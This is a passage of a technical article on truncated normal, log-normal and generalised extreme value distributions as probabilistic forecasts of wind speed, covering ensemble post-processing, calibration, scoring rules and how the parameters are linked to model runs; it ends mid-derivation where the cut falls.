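# Truncated normal, log-normal and generalised extreme value distributions as forecasts of non-negative quantities

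## Forecasting a quantity that cannot be negative

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every range of values that a future quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single number. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the predictive distribution. People who use these forecasts often care about a threshold. For example, a farmer may want to know the chance that the wind will stay light enough to spray pesticide, and a skipper may want to know the chance that it will become dangerous. Wind speed, like rainfall and river flow, cannot be negative, so the forecaster has to decide how the distribution should behave at zero.

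A common approach is to choose a family of distributions, meaning a formula with a few adjustable parameters, and set the parameters using the information available on the day. For wind speed, *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) lists three families. The truncated normal is a normal distribution cut at zero, and the log-normal is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. The truncated generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution comes from the theory of maxima and is also cut at zero. Forecasters have also used the GEV without the cut, which gives some probability to negative speeds.

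### From fifty model runs to one distribution

One example is a forecast, made one day ahead, of the highest wind speed at Frankfurt Airport on 19 March 2011. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran its model of the atmosphere 50 times, with small random changes to the starting conditions and the physics from run to run. Meteorologists call such a set of runs an ensemble forecast. The highest speed in each run is one possible value for the day's maximum, so the forecaster starts with 50 numbers.

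Those numbers are not yet a usable distribution. If no run reaches 15 m/s, counting runs puts the chance of 15 m/s at zero, which is not credible. The runs also tend to err systematically. On that day in Frankfurt they were too low and too close together (Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, 2013, *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*). Over a year of one-day forecasts at 228 German stations, the central 80% interval of the ensemble was on average only 1.0 m/s wide and contained the observed maximum only 26.6% of the time. Three days ahead, the intervals were about twice as wide but still contained the observation less than half the time.

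Newer models have the same fault. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, examined wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and AI-based ensembles at 9,246 stations in the second half of 2025. Both ensembles had far too little spread and a slight bias, and on average both did worse than a forecast that reused the 50 most recent observations. Part of the mismatch probably comes from scale, since the models' grid points are roughly 9 km and 30 km apart while an anemometer measures the wind at one spot.

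Statistical post-processing uses past pairs of forecast and observation to estimate how the two differ, then corrects today's ensemble accordingly. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS, or nonhomogeneous regression) produces a single distribution whose parameters are simple functions of the ensemble. Typically the centre follows the ensemble mean, and the spread may follow the ensemble variance. *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed* (Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2010) extended the method to wind speed with a truncated normal. To contain 80.4% of the observations in the German data, this model's 80% intervals had to be four times as wide as the ensemble's. In the 2025 data, post-processing greatly reduced the bias and the lack of spread but did not remove them.

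### What the family fixes in advance

The data set the parameters, but the forecaster picks the family beforehand, and some features of every later forecast follow from that choice alone.

*Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) prefers a truncated normal or log-normal distribution for wind speed, rather than the normal distribution that suits temperature, because wind speed cannot be negative and its distribution is skewed. A normal distribution with mean 2 m/s and standard deviation 1.5 m/s puts about 9% of its probability on negative wind speeds. With a mean of 10 m/s and the same standard deviation, that probability falls to about one in a hundred billion, so the bound at zero matters mostly on calm days. A truncated normal centred well above zero is almost symmetric, while a log-normal is always skewed to the right.

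The distribution family also supplies probabilities for events absent from the training data. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir fitted their models each day to the previous 30 days of data, pooled across all stations. If no severe gale hit Germany in those 30 days, the probability of one tomorrow comes almost entirely from the shape of the chosen curve. Relying on the curve is risky, and Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Point Forecasts* that rare extremes can invalidate the usual distributional assumptions. But the ability to estimate such probabilities is also much of the reason for using a family. Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery (2010) point out in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* that a parametric model can produce a distribution from sparse data, even when today's forecast has no close precedent in the training set.

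A forecaster can also estimate the quantiles of the distribution directly, without choosing a family. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) reports that such methods have become the best for forecasting wind power up to two days ahead, partly because the family that fits best can change over time and between wind farms. For wind speed the evidence is more mixed. Kocsis and Baran compared a truncated normal EMOS model with quantile regression, which assumes no family. EMOS had the better overall score for the first week, though the gap was statistically significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression was better calibrated throughout and clearly better at the 5th percentile, close to zero. They suggest that one possible reason for the early lead of EMOS is that it has so few parameters that they could fit it separately at every station,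 whereas quantile regression needed data pooled from groups of stations.

The choice of family is not the most important decision. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid* (2015) compared truncated normal, truncated logistic and gamma distributions over all of 2012. All three improved significantly on the raw ensemble, and the differences among them were consistent but very small. The truncated normal was visibly flawed in the tails, chiefly the upper one, which was somewhat too light. The choice of family seems to matter more on days with very low or very high wind speeds than on average days.

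### The long-run distribution and the distribution for one day

The large older literature on which distribution fits wind speed is easy to misapply to forecasting. It is usually about the long run, and looks for the curve that matches a histogram of every hourly wind speed at a site over a year or more.

In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Spatio-Temporal Models for Wind Speed Prediction*, Organ, Upton and colleagues (2025) fitted Weibull, gamma and log-normal distributions by maximum likelihood to hourly wind speeds at Ireland's 23 official weather stations. The Weibull had the highest likelihood at 11 stations, the gamma at 12 and the log-normal at none. The log-normal also missed the observed 95th percentile by 1.41 m/s on average, against 0.11 m/s for the Weibull. This was the right test for their purpose, which was to correct the readings of amateur weather stations by mapping them onto an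 estimate of the long-run distribution at each station's location.

A forecaster asks something else: given what today's ensemble shows, how is tomorrow's wind speed distributed? Write $x$ for the forecast information, $f(y\mid x)$ for the density of wind speed given that information, and $h(x)$ for how often each kind of forecast occurs. The long-run density is then a mixture over all the days,

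$$g(y)=\int f(y\mid x)\,h(x)\,dx .$$

The shape of $g$ depends on the mix of weather as well as on the uncertainty on any one day. Suppose each day's wind speed scatters symmetrically around its forecast, and most forecasts are for 4 or 5 m/s but a few are for 15 m/s. The pooled distribution then has a long right tail, although no single day's distribution does. The likelihoods at the Irish stations measure how well the curves fit $g$, not $f$. A log-normal can therefore fit the pooled data worse than another curve at every station and still be a reasonable description of the error around a forecast, which is the use that *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014) proposed for it.

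The Irish ranking is also limited because it did not include the truncated normal or the GEV, and because it concerned hourly averages. The Frankfurt forecast was for a daily maximum, the kind of quantity for which extreme value theory supports using the GEV.

Observations grouped by forecast are a better guide. Sloughter and colleagues took 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind speed in the Pacific Northwest, sorted the observations into bins according to what the model had predicted (below 5 knots, 5 to 10 knots, and so on), and fitted distributions inside each bin. Gamma distributions fitted well, and they fitted the raw speeds better than any power of the speeds. The mean and standard deviation of the fitted distributions both rose roughly linearly with the forecast, and the authors based the form of their model on this. Binning only approximates the relevant distribution, that of the observation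 given the forecast, because days within a bin still differ.

### Calibration and sharpness

Comparing families of distributions requires a way to score their forecasts. A probabilistic forecast is hard to score on a single case because the forecast is a whole curve and the outcome is one number. Forecasters therefore look at many cases together and assess two properties.

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, across all the occasions when it gives a 10% chance of wind above 12 m/s, the wind should exceed 12 m/s about one time in ten. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define the goal as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

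The standard check on calibration is the probability integral transform, or PIT. If $F$ is the predictive distribution function and $y$ the observation, the PIT is $F(y)$, the forecast probability of a value at or below $y$. For a calibrated forecast, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape means too many observations fell in the tails, usually because the predictive distributions were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope suggests bias. For a raw ensemble, the equivalent is a histogram of the observation's rank among the members.

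A flat PIT histogram is necessary but far from sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 cases. For each, they drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the observation from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the second distribution. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run behaviour and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both had essentially flat PIT histograms, but the 90% intervals averaged 3.29 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes a gap of this kind purely to differences in the information the forecasts use. The two forecasters correspond to the distributions $f$ and $g$ in the wind example, and a PIT histogram alone cannot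 distinguish them.

### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one penalty for each pair of forecast and observation. It is proper if a forecaster who issues the true distribution gets the lowest expected penalty, so there is no incentive to hedge. Two proper scores are the most widely used in this field.

The logarithmic score is $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is now the predictive density. It looks only at the height of the curve where the observation fell, so an observation in a region with almost no density costs a great deal. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole distribution function with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation:

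$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 when $z$ is at least the observation $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both scores. The CRPS has the same unit as the observations, here m/s, and equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one value.

A simple forecast shows how it works. Suppose that the forecaster considers every wind speed between 4 and 12 m/s equally likely, so that $F(z)=(z-4)/8$ on that range, and the observed speed is 10 m/s. Below 10 the step is at 0 and the gap is $F(z)$. Above 10 the step is at 1 and the gap is $F(z)-1$. Therefore

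$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{4}^{10}\Bigl(\frac{z-4}{8}\Bigr)^2dz+\int_{10}^{12}\Bigl(\frac{z-12}{8}\Bigr)^2dz=\frac{216}{192}+\frac{8}{192}\approx 1.17\ \text{m/s}.$$

The CRPS also equals $E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Here the average distance from a draw to the observation is 2.5 m/s and the average distance between two draws is 2.67 m/s, so the score is again 2.5 − 1.33 = 1.17 m/s. The same formula can score the raw model runs of an ensemble without fitting a curve to them.

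A bolder forecaster spreads the probability evenly between 7 and 9 m/s. With 10 m/s observed, the CRPS is 1.67, which is worse than for the cautious forecast. If the wind had been 8 m/s, the bold forecast would have scored 0.17 and the cautious one 0.67. The logarithmic score penalises the miss at 10 m/s much more heavily. It is infinite for the bold forecast, which has zero density there, and $\log 8\approx 2.08$ for the cautious one.

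In the simulation with the two forecasters, both scores ranked the ideal forecaster above the climatological one, which the PIT could not do. The mean CRPS was 0.56 against 0.78, and the mean logarithmic score was 1.41 against 1.75. On the German wind data, the mean CRPS was 1.54 m/s for a forecast made from the previous 30 days of observations, 1.26 m/s for the raw ensemble, 1.05 m/s for the truncated normal and 1.04 m/s for the GEV. Post-processing with the truncated normal lowered the raw ensemble's mean CRPS by 0.21 m/s, and using the GEV instead lowered it by only another 0.01 m/s.

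Differences as small as the second one call for caution. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated observations from a known normal distribution and scored several families fitted to training samples. With 1,000 cases, the CRPS ranked the log-normal above the fitted normal, although the normal was the correct family. The logarithmic score ranked them correctly, and with a million cases both scores did. They explain that the logarithmic score is more sensitive to the shape of a distribution because it penalises outliers heavily. This also makes it less robust, since a single freak gust can dominate an average. They recommend using several scores and reporting confidence intervals for them.

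## The three distributions

Forecasters use μ for the location and σ for the spread in all three families, but these parameters have different meanings in each. In the truncated normal, μ is a wind speed but not the average speed. In the log-normal, μ is the average of the logarithm of the speed. In the GEV, μ is the speed that the wind stays below with a probability of about 37%. Anyone who compares published parameters across families has to convert them first.

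### The truncated normal

Take a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, delete the part below zero, and divide what remains by its total probability so that it adds up to one again. The part above zero has probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the density of the truncated normal is therefore

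$$f(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\frac{\varphi\bigl((y-\mu)/\sigma\bigr)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)},\qquad y\ge 0,$$

and zero for negative $y$. The distribution function is

$$F(y)=\frac{\Phi\bigl((y-\mu)/\sigma\bigr)-\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)},\qquad y\ge 0.$$

Lerch and Thorarinsdottir omit the subtracted term in their printed version. Without it, the function exceeds 1 at high wind speeds, so the omission is presumably an error in the text.

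The cut removes only low values, so the mean of what is left must be higher than $\mu$. To find out by how much, write $y=\mu+\sigma z$ and average $z$ over the part that survives. The integral of $z\varphi(z)$ from $-\mu/\sigma$ upwards is $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, which gives

$$\text{mean}=\mu+\sigma\lambda,\qquad \text{variance}=\sigma^2\Bigl(1-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\lambda-\lambda^2\Bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}.$$

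The correction depends only on how many standard deviations $\mu$ lies above zero. With $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=1.5$ m/s, it is too small to measure. With $\mu=2$ and the same $\sigma$, the mean is 2.27 m/s and the standard deviation is 1.28 m/s. The location $\mu$ can even be negative. With $\mu=-1$ and $\sigma=1.5$, the distribution is a valid forecast of light wind, with a mean of 0.90 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.74 m/s. A user who reads $\mu$ as the expected wind speed will therefore underestimate it on calm days, and will get a negative speed on the calmest days.

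Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting applied the truncated normal to wind ensembles, using the University of Washington's ensemble to forecast maximum wind speed 48 hours ahead over the Pacific Northwest. The distribution has the same two parameters as the ordinary normal, and its CRPS has an exact formula, so a computer can fit it quickly. They call the method censored regression in the title of their paper. Strictly, censoring means moving the probability below zero onto zero, whereas later papers, including one by Thorarinsdottir herself, describe the model as a normal distribution truncated at zero.

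The truncated normal became the standard model, but Lerch (2016) writes in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events* that it often fails to capture the heavy right tail of wind speed observations. The log-normal and the GEV were two attempts to put more probability in that tail.

### The log-normal

If the logarithm of the wind speed is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the density of the speed itself is

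$$f(y)=\frac{1}{y\,\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\log y-\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad y>0.$$

No cut is necessary, because the logarithm exists only for positive numbers. The factor $1/y$ comes from the change of scale: a step of fixed size in $\log y$ covers a wider range of speeds when $y$ is large. The mean $m$ and variance $v$ are

$$m=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2},\qquad v=e^{2\mu+\sigma^2}\bigl(e^{\sigma^2}-1\bigr).$$

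Forecasters usually need to go the other way. An ensemble is in m/s, so it is natural to let it set the mean and variance of the forecast in those units and then to work out $\mu$ and $\sigma$:

$$\mu=\log\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{v+m^2}}\right),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\log\!\left(1+\frac{v}{m^2}\right)}.$$

Suppose the log-normal forecast should have a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, so that $m=6$ and $v=4$. Then $v/m^2=4/36\approx0.111$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{\log 1.111}\approx0.325$. The location is $\mu=\log(m^2/\sqrt{v+m^2})=\log(36/\sqrt{40})\approx\log 5.692\approx1.74$. Putting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ back into the first pair of formulas returns the mean of 6 and the variance of 4.

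The value $\sigma=0.325$ has no unit and is easiest to read as a factor. The median of the forecast is $e^{\mu}=5.69$ m/s. One standard deviation up on the logarithmic scale multiplies the median by $e^{0.325}\approx1.38$ and gives 7.9 m/s, while one standard deviation down divides it by 1.38 and gives 4.1 m/s. The upper step is 2.2 m/s and the lower one 1.6 m/s. A log-normal forecast thus assumes that errors are proportional, so the wind is as likely to exceed 1.38 times the median as to fall below the median divided by 1.38.

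The log-normal has only two parameters, so once the forecaster has set the mean and the variance, the tail cannot be adjusted separately. The skewness, the usual measure of asymmetry, is $3c+c^3$, where $c=\sqrt v/m$ is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. In the example $c$ is one third and the skewness is 1.04. If the mean rises to 12 m/s and the standard deviation stays at 2 m/s, the skewness drops to about 0.5. The log-normal therefore gets closer to a normal distribution, which has zero skewness, as the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean.

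Baran and Lerch proposed the log-normal for EMOS in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*. They preferred it to the truncated normal at high wind speeds because its upper tail is heavier. They also favoured it over the GEV because it gives no probability to negative speeds and its CRPS has a simple exact formula, which makes estimation faster and numerically more stable. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012) had already noted, in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, that wind engineers generally assume a log-normal distribution for the gust factor, which is the ratio of the peak gust to the mean wind, minus one.

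### The generalised extreme value distribution

The truncated normal and the log-normal are convenient curves. The GEV has a theorem behind it, which is the main reason forecasters tried it.

The largest of $m$ independent values from a distribution function $K$ is at or below $y$ exactly when all $m$ values are, so its distribution function is $K(y)^m$. As $m$ grows, this power shrinks to zero at every $y$ below the top of the range, so the maximum has to be shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on $m$ to have a useful limit. The extremal types theorem states that if the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges to one that is not concentrated on a single point, that limit is a GEV distribution. This is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit the first statement of the theorem to Fisher and Tippett and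 a more rigorous derivation to Gnedenko.

The exponential distribution, with $K(y)=1-e^{-y}$, shows the mechanism. The maximum of $m$ draws climbs like $\log m$, so subtract $\log m$ from it. The probability that the result is at or below $z$ is

$$\bigl(1-e^{-(z+\log m)}\bigr)^m=\Bigl(1-\frac{e^{-z}}{m}\Bigr)^m\;\longrightarrow\;\exp(-e^{-z}),$$

and the limit is a member of the GEV family. The convergence is fast here. With $m=24$, the exact probability and the limit never differ by more than 0.012.

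The general form has three parameters, a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma>0$ and a shape $\xi$:

$$G(y)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\dfrac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}, & \xi\neq0,\\[2ex] \exp\!\left\{-\exp\!\left[-\dfrac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right]\right\}, & \xi=0,\end{cases}$$

wherever $1+\xi(y-\mu)/\sigma$ is positive. Setting $y=\mu$ gives $G(\mu)=e^{-1}\approx0.37$ for every $\xi$, which is where the 37% comes from. Smith and Weissman attribute this single formula to von Mises. It then lay neglected for many years, and its revival owed a good deal to a British meteorologist, A. F. Jenkinson.

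The shape parameter decides which values are possible:

- If $\xi>0$, the distribution is of Fréchet type. It has a lowest possible value, $\mu-\sigma/\xi$, no highest one, and an upper tail that falls off like a power of $y$.
- If $\xi=0$, it is the Gumbel distribution. Every real number is possible, and the upper tail falls off exponentially.
- If $\xi<0$, it is of Weibull type. There is no lowest value, but there is a highest one, again at $\mu-\sigma/\xi$, which now lies above $\mu$.

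The GEV formula does not fix the lower end of the range at zero, so an untruncated GEV can give probability to negative values. The Weibull type of GEV is the mirror image of the Weibull distribution that people fit to long-term wind records.

The mean and variance involve the gamma function. With $g_k=\Gamma(1-k\xi)$ and $\xi\ne0$,

$$\text{mean}=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}(g_1-1)\ \ (\xi<1),\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\xi^2}\bigl(g_2-g_1^2\bigr)\ \ (\xi<\tfrac12).$$

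For $\xi=0$, the generalised extreme value distribution has mean $\mu+0.577\,\sigma$ and variance $\pi^2\sigma^2/6$. When $\xi\ge 1/2$, the upper tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, and when $\xi\ge 1$ the mean is infinite too.

The following table gives the parameters that produce a mean of 6 m/s and a variance of 4 in each family. The values of $\xi$ are examples.

| Distribution | μ | σ | ξ | Median (m/s) | Possible values (m/s) |
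|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 5.99 | 2.01 | – | 5.99 | 0 and above |
| Log-normal | 1.74 | 0.325 | – | 5.69 | above 0 |
| GEV, Weibull type | 5.15 | 1.75 | −0.1 | 5.78 | up to 22.6 |
| GEV, Gumbel | 5.10 | 1.56 | 0 | 5.67 | all |
| GEV, Fréchet type | 5.08 | 1.34 | 0.1 | 5.58 | −8.3 and above |

All five curves have the same mean and spread. The GEV's third parameter, the shape, lets the forecaster change the tail while keeping both fixed, which the truncated normal and log-normal don't allow. But the shape also has to be estimated from the data, and Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir found that it is very sensitive to which days are in the sample, so they kept it the same for all days instead of letting it vary with the weather.

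### Is a day long enough to be a block?

Statisticians usually apply the theorem by cutting a long record into blocks, often of a year, and fitting a GEV to the blocks' highest values. Engineers have long used such fits to estimate the strongest wind in 50 years. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir applied the idea to ensemble forecasts. They wanted to predict the highest of the day's 24 hourly readings, each a ten-minute average. This is a block maximum, so extreme value theory suggests a GEV.

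The extreme value theorem only suggests a generalised extreme value distribution for the daily maximum wind speed, because it describes a limit as blocks grow longer and guarantees nothing about a block of 24 hours. It also assumes independent draws from a single distribution, but wind speeds in consecutive hours are correlated and, in most places, their distribution varies with the time of day.

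The theorem extends to dependent series whose statistical behaviour is stable over time, as Belzile and Davison (2026) set out in *How long should a block be?*. The limit is still a GEV as long as extremes far apart in time are nearly independent, but dependence can shorten the effective length of the block. The extremal index, $\theta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much high values cluster, and $1/\theta$ is roughly the average length of a cluster. For long blocks, the maximum of $m$ dependent values behaves like the maximum of $m\theta$ independent ones.

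In one of the simulated series in their paper, each value has a Gumbel distribution with location 0 and scale 1, and the maximum of $m$ consecutive values is exactly Gumbel with location $\log[1+(m-1)\theta]$. If strong winds come in clusters of about six hours, $\theta$ is one sixth, and the maximum of 24 values has the same distribution as the maximum of fewer than five independent ones. For exponential draws, the limiting distribution has an error of up to 0.058 for the maximum of five values, about five times the error for 24.

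A fitted GEV can do better than these numbers suggest, because the fit does not have to use the limiting shape. According to Belzile and Davison, a somewhat different $\xi$ usually gives a better approximation for finite blocks. In their calculations with maxima of 30 independent draws from normal and Weibull distributions, the best such GEV was nearly indistinguishable from the exact distribution. But the best shape depends on the block length and changes slowly as blocks get longer. A good fit to the bulk of the daily maxima is therefore weak evidence about gales stronger than any in the data.

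They also devised a test of whether a given block is long enough. It rests on the property that singles out the GEV family. The largest of several independent GEV values is again a GEV value, with the same shape and with

$$\mu_m=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{m^{\xi}-1}{\xi},\qquad \sigma_m=\sigma\,m^{\xi}$$

For $\xi=0$, $\mu_m=\mu+\sigma\log m$ and $\sigma_m=\sigma$. If daily maxima follow a GEV, these formulas predict the distribution of two-day and four-day maxima, which can be compared with the data.

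Belzile and Davison ran the test on 921 daily maximum gusts, recorded each January from 1996 to 2026 at Cheeseboro in southern California. Daily blocks clearly failed, because the GEV fitted to them greatly overestimated the 20 largest gusts and implied 50-year gusts far above 92 mph, the highest in the record. Two-day blocks were still slightly too short. Fits to blocks of four days or more agreed with one another, and the four-day fit gave a median of about 87 mph for the 50-year maximum.

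The GEV fits daily maxima better in some other wind records. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir fitted a GEV with a seasonal cycle to 3,104 daily peak gusts at Valkenburg in the Netherlands. The fit was acceptable overall, with a shape parameter of about −0.02, close to the Gumbel case, although it slightly overestimated the high quantiles. *From Winter Storm Thermodynamics to Wind Gust Extremes* (2025) compared several definitions of a block for storm gusts in 15 geographical clusters. The quality of the fit varied by region and depended strongly on the definition. The study ultimately used daily maxima, although a GEV cannot represent the gusts accurately in some regions, such as the Alps.

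Gusts are also better candidates for the generalised extreme value distribution than the German wind speeds. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir define a gust as the highest three-second average in a period, so even an hourly peak is the maximum over some 1,200 separate three-second intervals. Like the 24 readings per day in Germany, these are strongly dependent, but there are many more of them.

All of these fits concern the long-run distribution of the maxima. The Valkenburg data show that a GEV can fail in a different way as the distribution for a single day. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir let the location and scale depend on the mean wind, rainfall and pressure observed that day, then calculated residuals by standardising each observation by that day's fitted distribution. The model described the lowest 99% of the residuals well but underestimated the top 1%, the opposite of the error in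 the long-run fit. This happened only on days when the mean wind was below its top quarter, and strong gusts are very unlikely on such days. The result is fairly encouraging for forecasters, though the study used observed weather in place of a forecast and covered a single station.

The shape can also change. In the German forecasts of Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, the fitted GEV had a positive shape (Fréchet type) in about 99.5% of cases. Their pooling of stations may be one reason for the difference from Valkenburg, since mixing places with different errors tends to fatten the tails.

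Forecasters have used the GEV even where the theorem does not apply. Lerch compared the families on three data sets. The German data are maxima of 24 readings, and the Pacific Northwest data are maxima over 12 hours, but the Hungarian data are wind speeds at a single time. For the Hungarian data the GEV is simply a flexible, skewed curve with three parameters, and its scores have to justify its use, as they would for any other distribution.

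Rainfall adds a difficulty because a short block may contain no rain. Belzile and Davison studied three-day summer rainfall totals at Abisko in northern Sweden. Maxima close to zero from dry weeks pushed the estimated shape parameter strongly upwards, which would make extreme rain look far too likely. They therefore recorded any maximum under 10 mm only as "below 10 mm", which applied to 62% of the weekly maxima, 19% of the monthly ones and none of the yearly ones. Weekly blocks still failed the test.

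### The truncated GEV

Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model*, proposed cutting the GEV at zero in the same way as the normal, in order to keep its upper tail and remove the negative wind speeds. If $G$ is the GEV distribution function above, the truncated version is

$$G_0(y)=\frac{G(y)-G(0)}{1-G(0)},\qquad y\ge0,$$

provided that $G(0)$ is less than 1. It has the same three parameters. Where $G(0)=0$, as for a Fréchet-type GEV whose lowest possible value is above zero, the cut changes nothing.

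## From a forecast to the parameters

Each of these formulas needs values for $\mu$, $\sigma$ and, in the GEV, $\xi$. In EMOS, the forecaster first picks link functions, which are simple formulas that calculate these parameters from a day's ensemble using a few unknown coefficients. The forecaster then estimates the coefficients from past ensembles and the wind speeds that followed them.

### The link functions

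Write $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for the ensemble members, $\bar f$ for their mean and $S^2$ for their variance. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting's model for the truncated normal is

$$\mu=a_0+a_1f_1+\dots+a_Mf_M,\qquad \sigma^2=b_0+b_1S^2 .$$

Both formulas are affine, meaning that each is a constant plus a weighted sum. The constant $a_0$ corrects a steady bias, and $b_0$ adds the spread that the ensemble lacks every day. If $b_1$ is large, the forecast widens whenever the model runs disagree. All the coefficients except $a_0$ must be zero or positive.

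A separate weight for each member makes sense only if each member keeps its own characteristics from one forecast to the next. The eight members of the University of Washington ensemble do, because they take their starting conditions from different sources. The 50 ECMWF members differ only by random perturbations, so they share one weight, and the location becomes $\mu=a_0+a_1\bar f$. The Hungarian ensemble has one unperturbed run and ten perturbed ones, so it needs two weights.

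For the log-normal, Baran and Lerch use the same inputs in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, but apply them to the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the wind speed. With a single weight,

$$m=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\bar f,\qquad v=\beta_0+\beta_1S^2 ,$$

and the conversion formulas given earlier turn $m$ and $v$ into $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For the GEV, Lerch and Thorarinsdottir chose

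$$\mu=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\bar f,\qquad \sigma=\sigma_0+\sigma_1\bar f,\qquad \xi\ \text{constant}.$$

The truncated GEV of Baran and colleagues has the same links.

Lerch and Thorarinsdottir left the ensemble variance out of the GEV formulas because of a selection procedure they ran on data from February to April 2010, before their main test. The procedure multiplies each candidate coefficient by a switch that is either 0 or 1, then runs a long random simulation in which settings that explain the data better come up more often. A predictor's inclusion probability is the share of the simulation in which its switch is 1. In both the location and the scale, this probability was very high for the ensemble mean and below 0.1% for the ensemble variance.

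The size of a forecast error therefore seems to depend more on the forecast wind speed than on how much the ensemble members disagree, at least when sheltered and exposed stations share one set of coefficients. Sloughter and colleagues also found that the spread of the observations rises with the forecast. For the truncated GEV, Baran and colleagues tried making the scale depend on the ensemble mean, the standard deviation, the variance or the mean absolute difference between members, and the ensemble mean gave the best forecasts.

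### One ensemble, three distributions

For example, an ensemble of five runs might give 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9 m/s, with mean 8 and variance 1. The coefficients below are invented for illustration.

- Truncated normal: $\mu=0.4+0.95\times8=8.0$ and $\sigma^2=3+1\times1=4$, so $\sigma=2$.
- Log-normal: $m=0.4+0.95\times8=8.0$ and $v=3+1\times1=4$. The conversion gives $\mu=2.05$ and $\sigma=0.246$.
- GEV: $\mu=0.28+0.85\times8=7.08$ and $\sigma=0.3+0.13\times8=1.34$, with $\xi=0.1$.

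All three distributions have a mean of 8.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.0 m/s. With the same coefficients, two other ensembles give the following means and standard deviations, in m/s.

| Ensemble | Truncated normal | Log-normal | GEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 8.0 and 2.0 | 8.0 and 2.0 | 8.0 and 2.0 |
| 6, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 8.0 and 2.6 | 8.0 and 2.6 | 8.0 and 2.0 |
| 13, 13, 14, 15, 15 | 13.7 and 2.0 | 13.7 and 2.0 | 13.6 and 3.2 |

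When the runs spread out around the same mean, the truncated normal and the log-normal widen and the GEV does not change. When the whole ensemble moves up, only the GEV widens. The log-normal becomes more symmetric in the last row, with its skewness falling from 0.77 to 0.44. In practice, ensembles often spread out as the wind rises, which would offset part of this fall in skewness.

In published comparisons of the truncated normal with the GEV, the two forecasts thus usually differ in their rule for the spread as well as in their distribution family. If the GEV scores better on windy days, its scale formula may be part of the reason.

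Other links are possible, and a neural network can replace the affine formulas. Gaetan, Giummolè and Mameli, in *Calibrated EMOS*, made the logarithm of the GEV scale an affine function of the logarithm of the ensemble mean, which keeps the scale positive. They found that the choice hardly mattered. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, linked the ensemble to the GEV's mean instead of its location. If $\mu$ stays fixed, increasing $\sigma$ also raises the mean. In the example above, raising $\sigma$ from 1.34 to 2 would add 0.45 m/s to the expected wind speed, even though the forecaster only meant to express more uncertainty.

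### Estimating the coefficients

The forecaster picks a scoring rule, computes its average over a set of past forecasts and observations, and searches numerically for the coefficients that minimise this average. Minimising the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the classical method, and minimising the CRPS is called minimum CRPS estimation.

An exact formula for the CRPS keeps the search fast. For the truncated normal, with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $p=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$,

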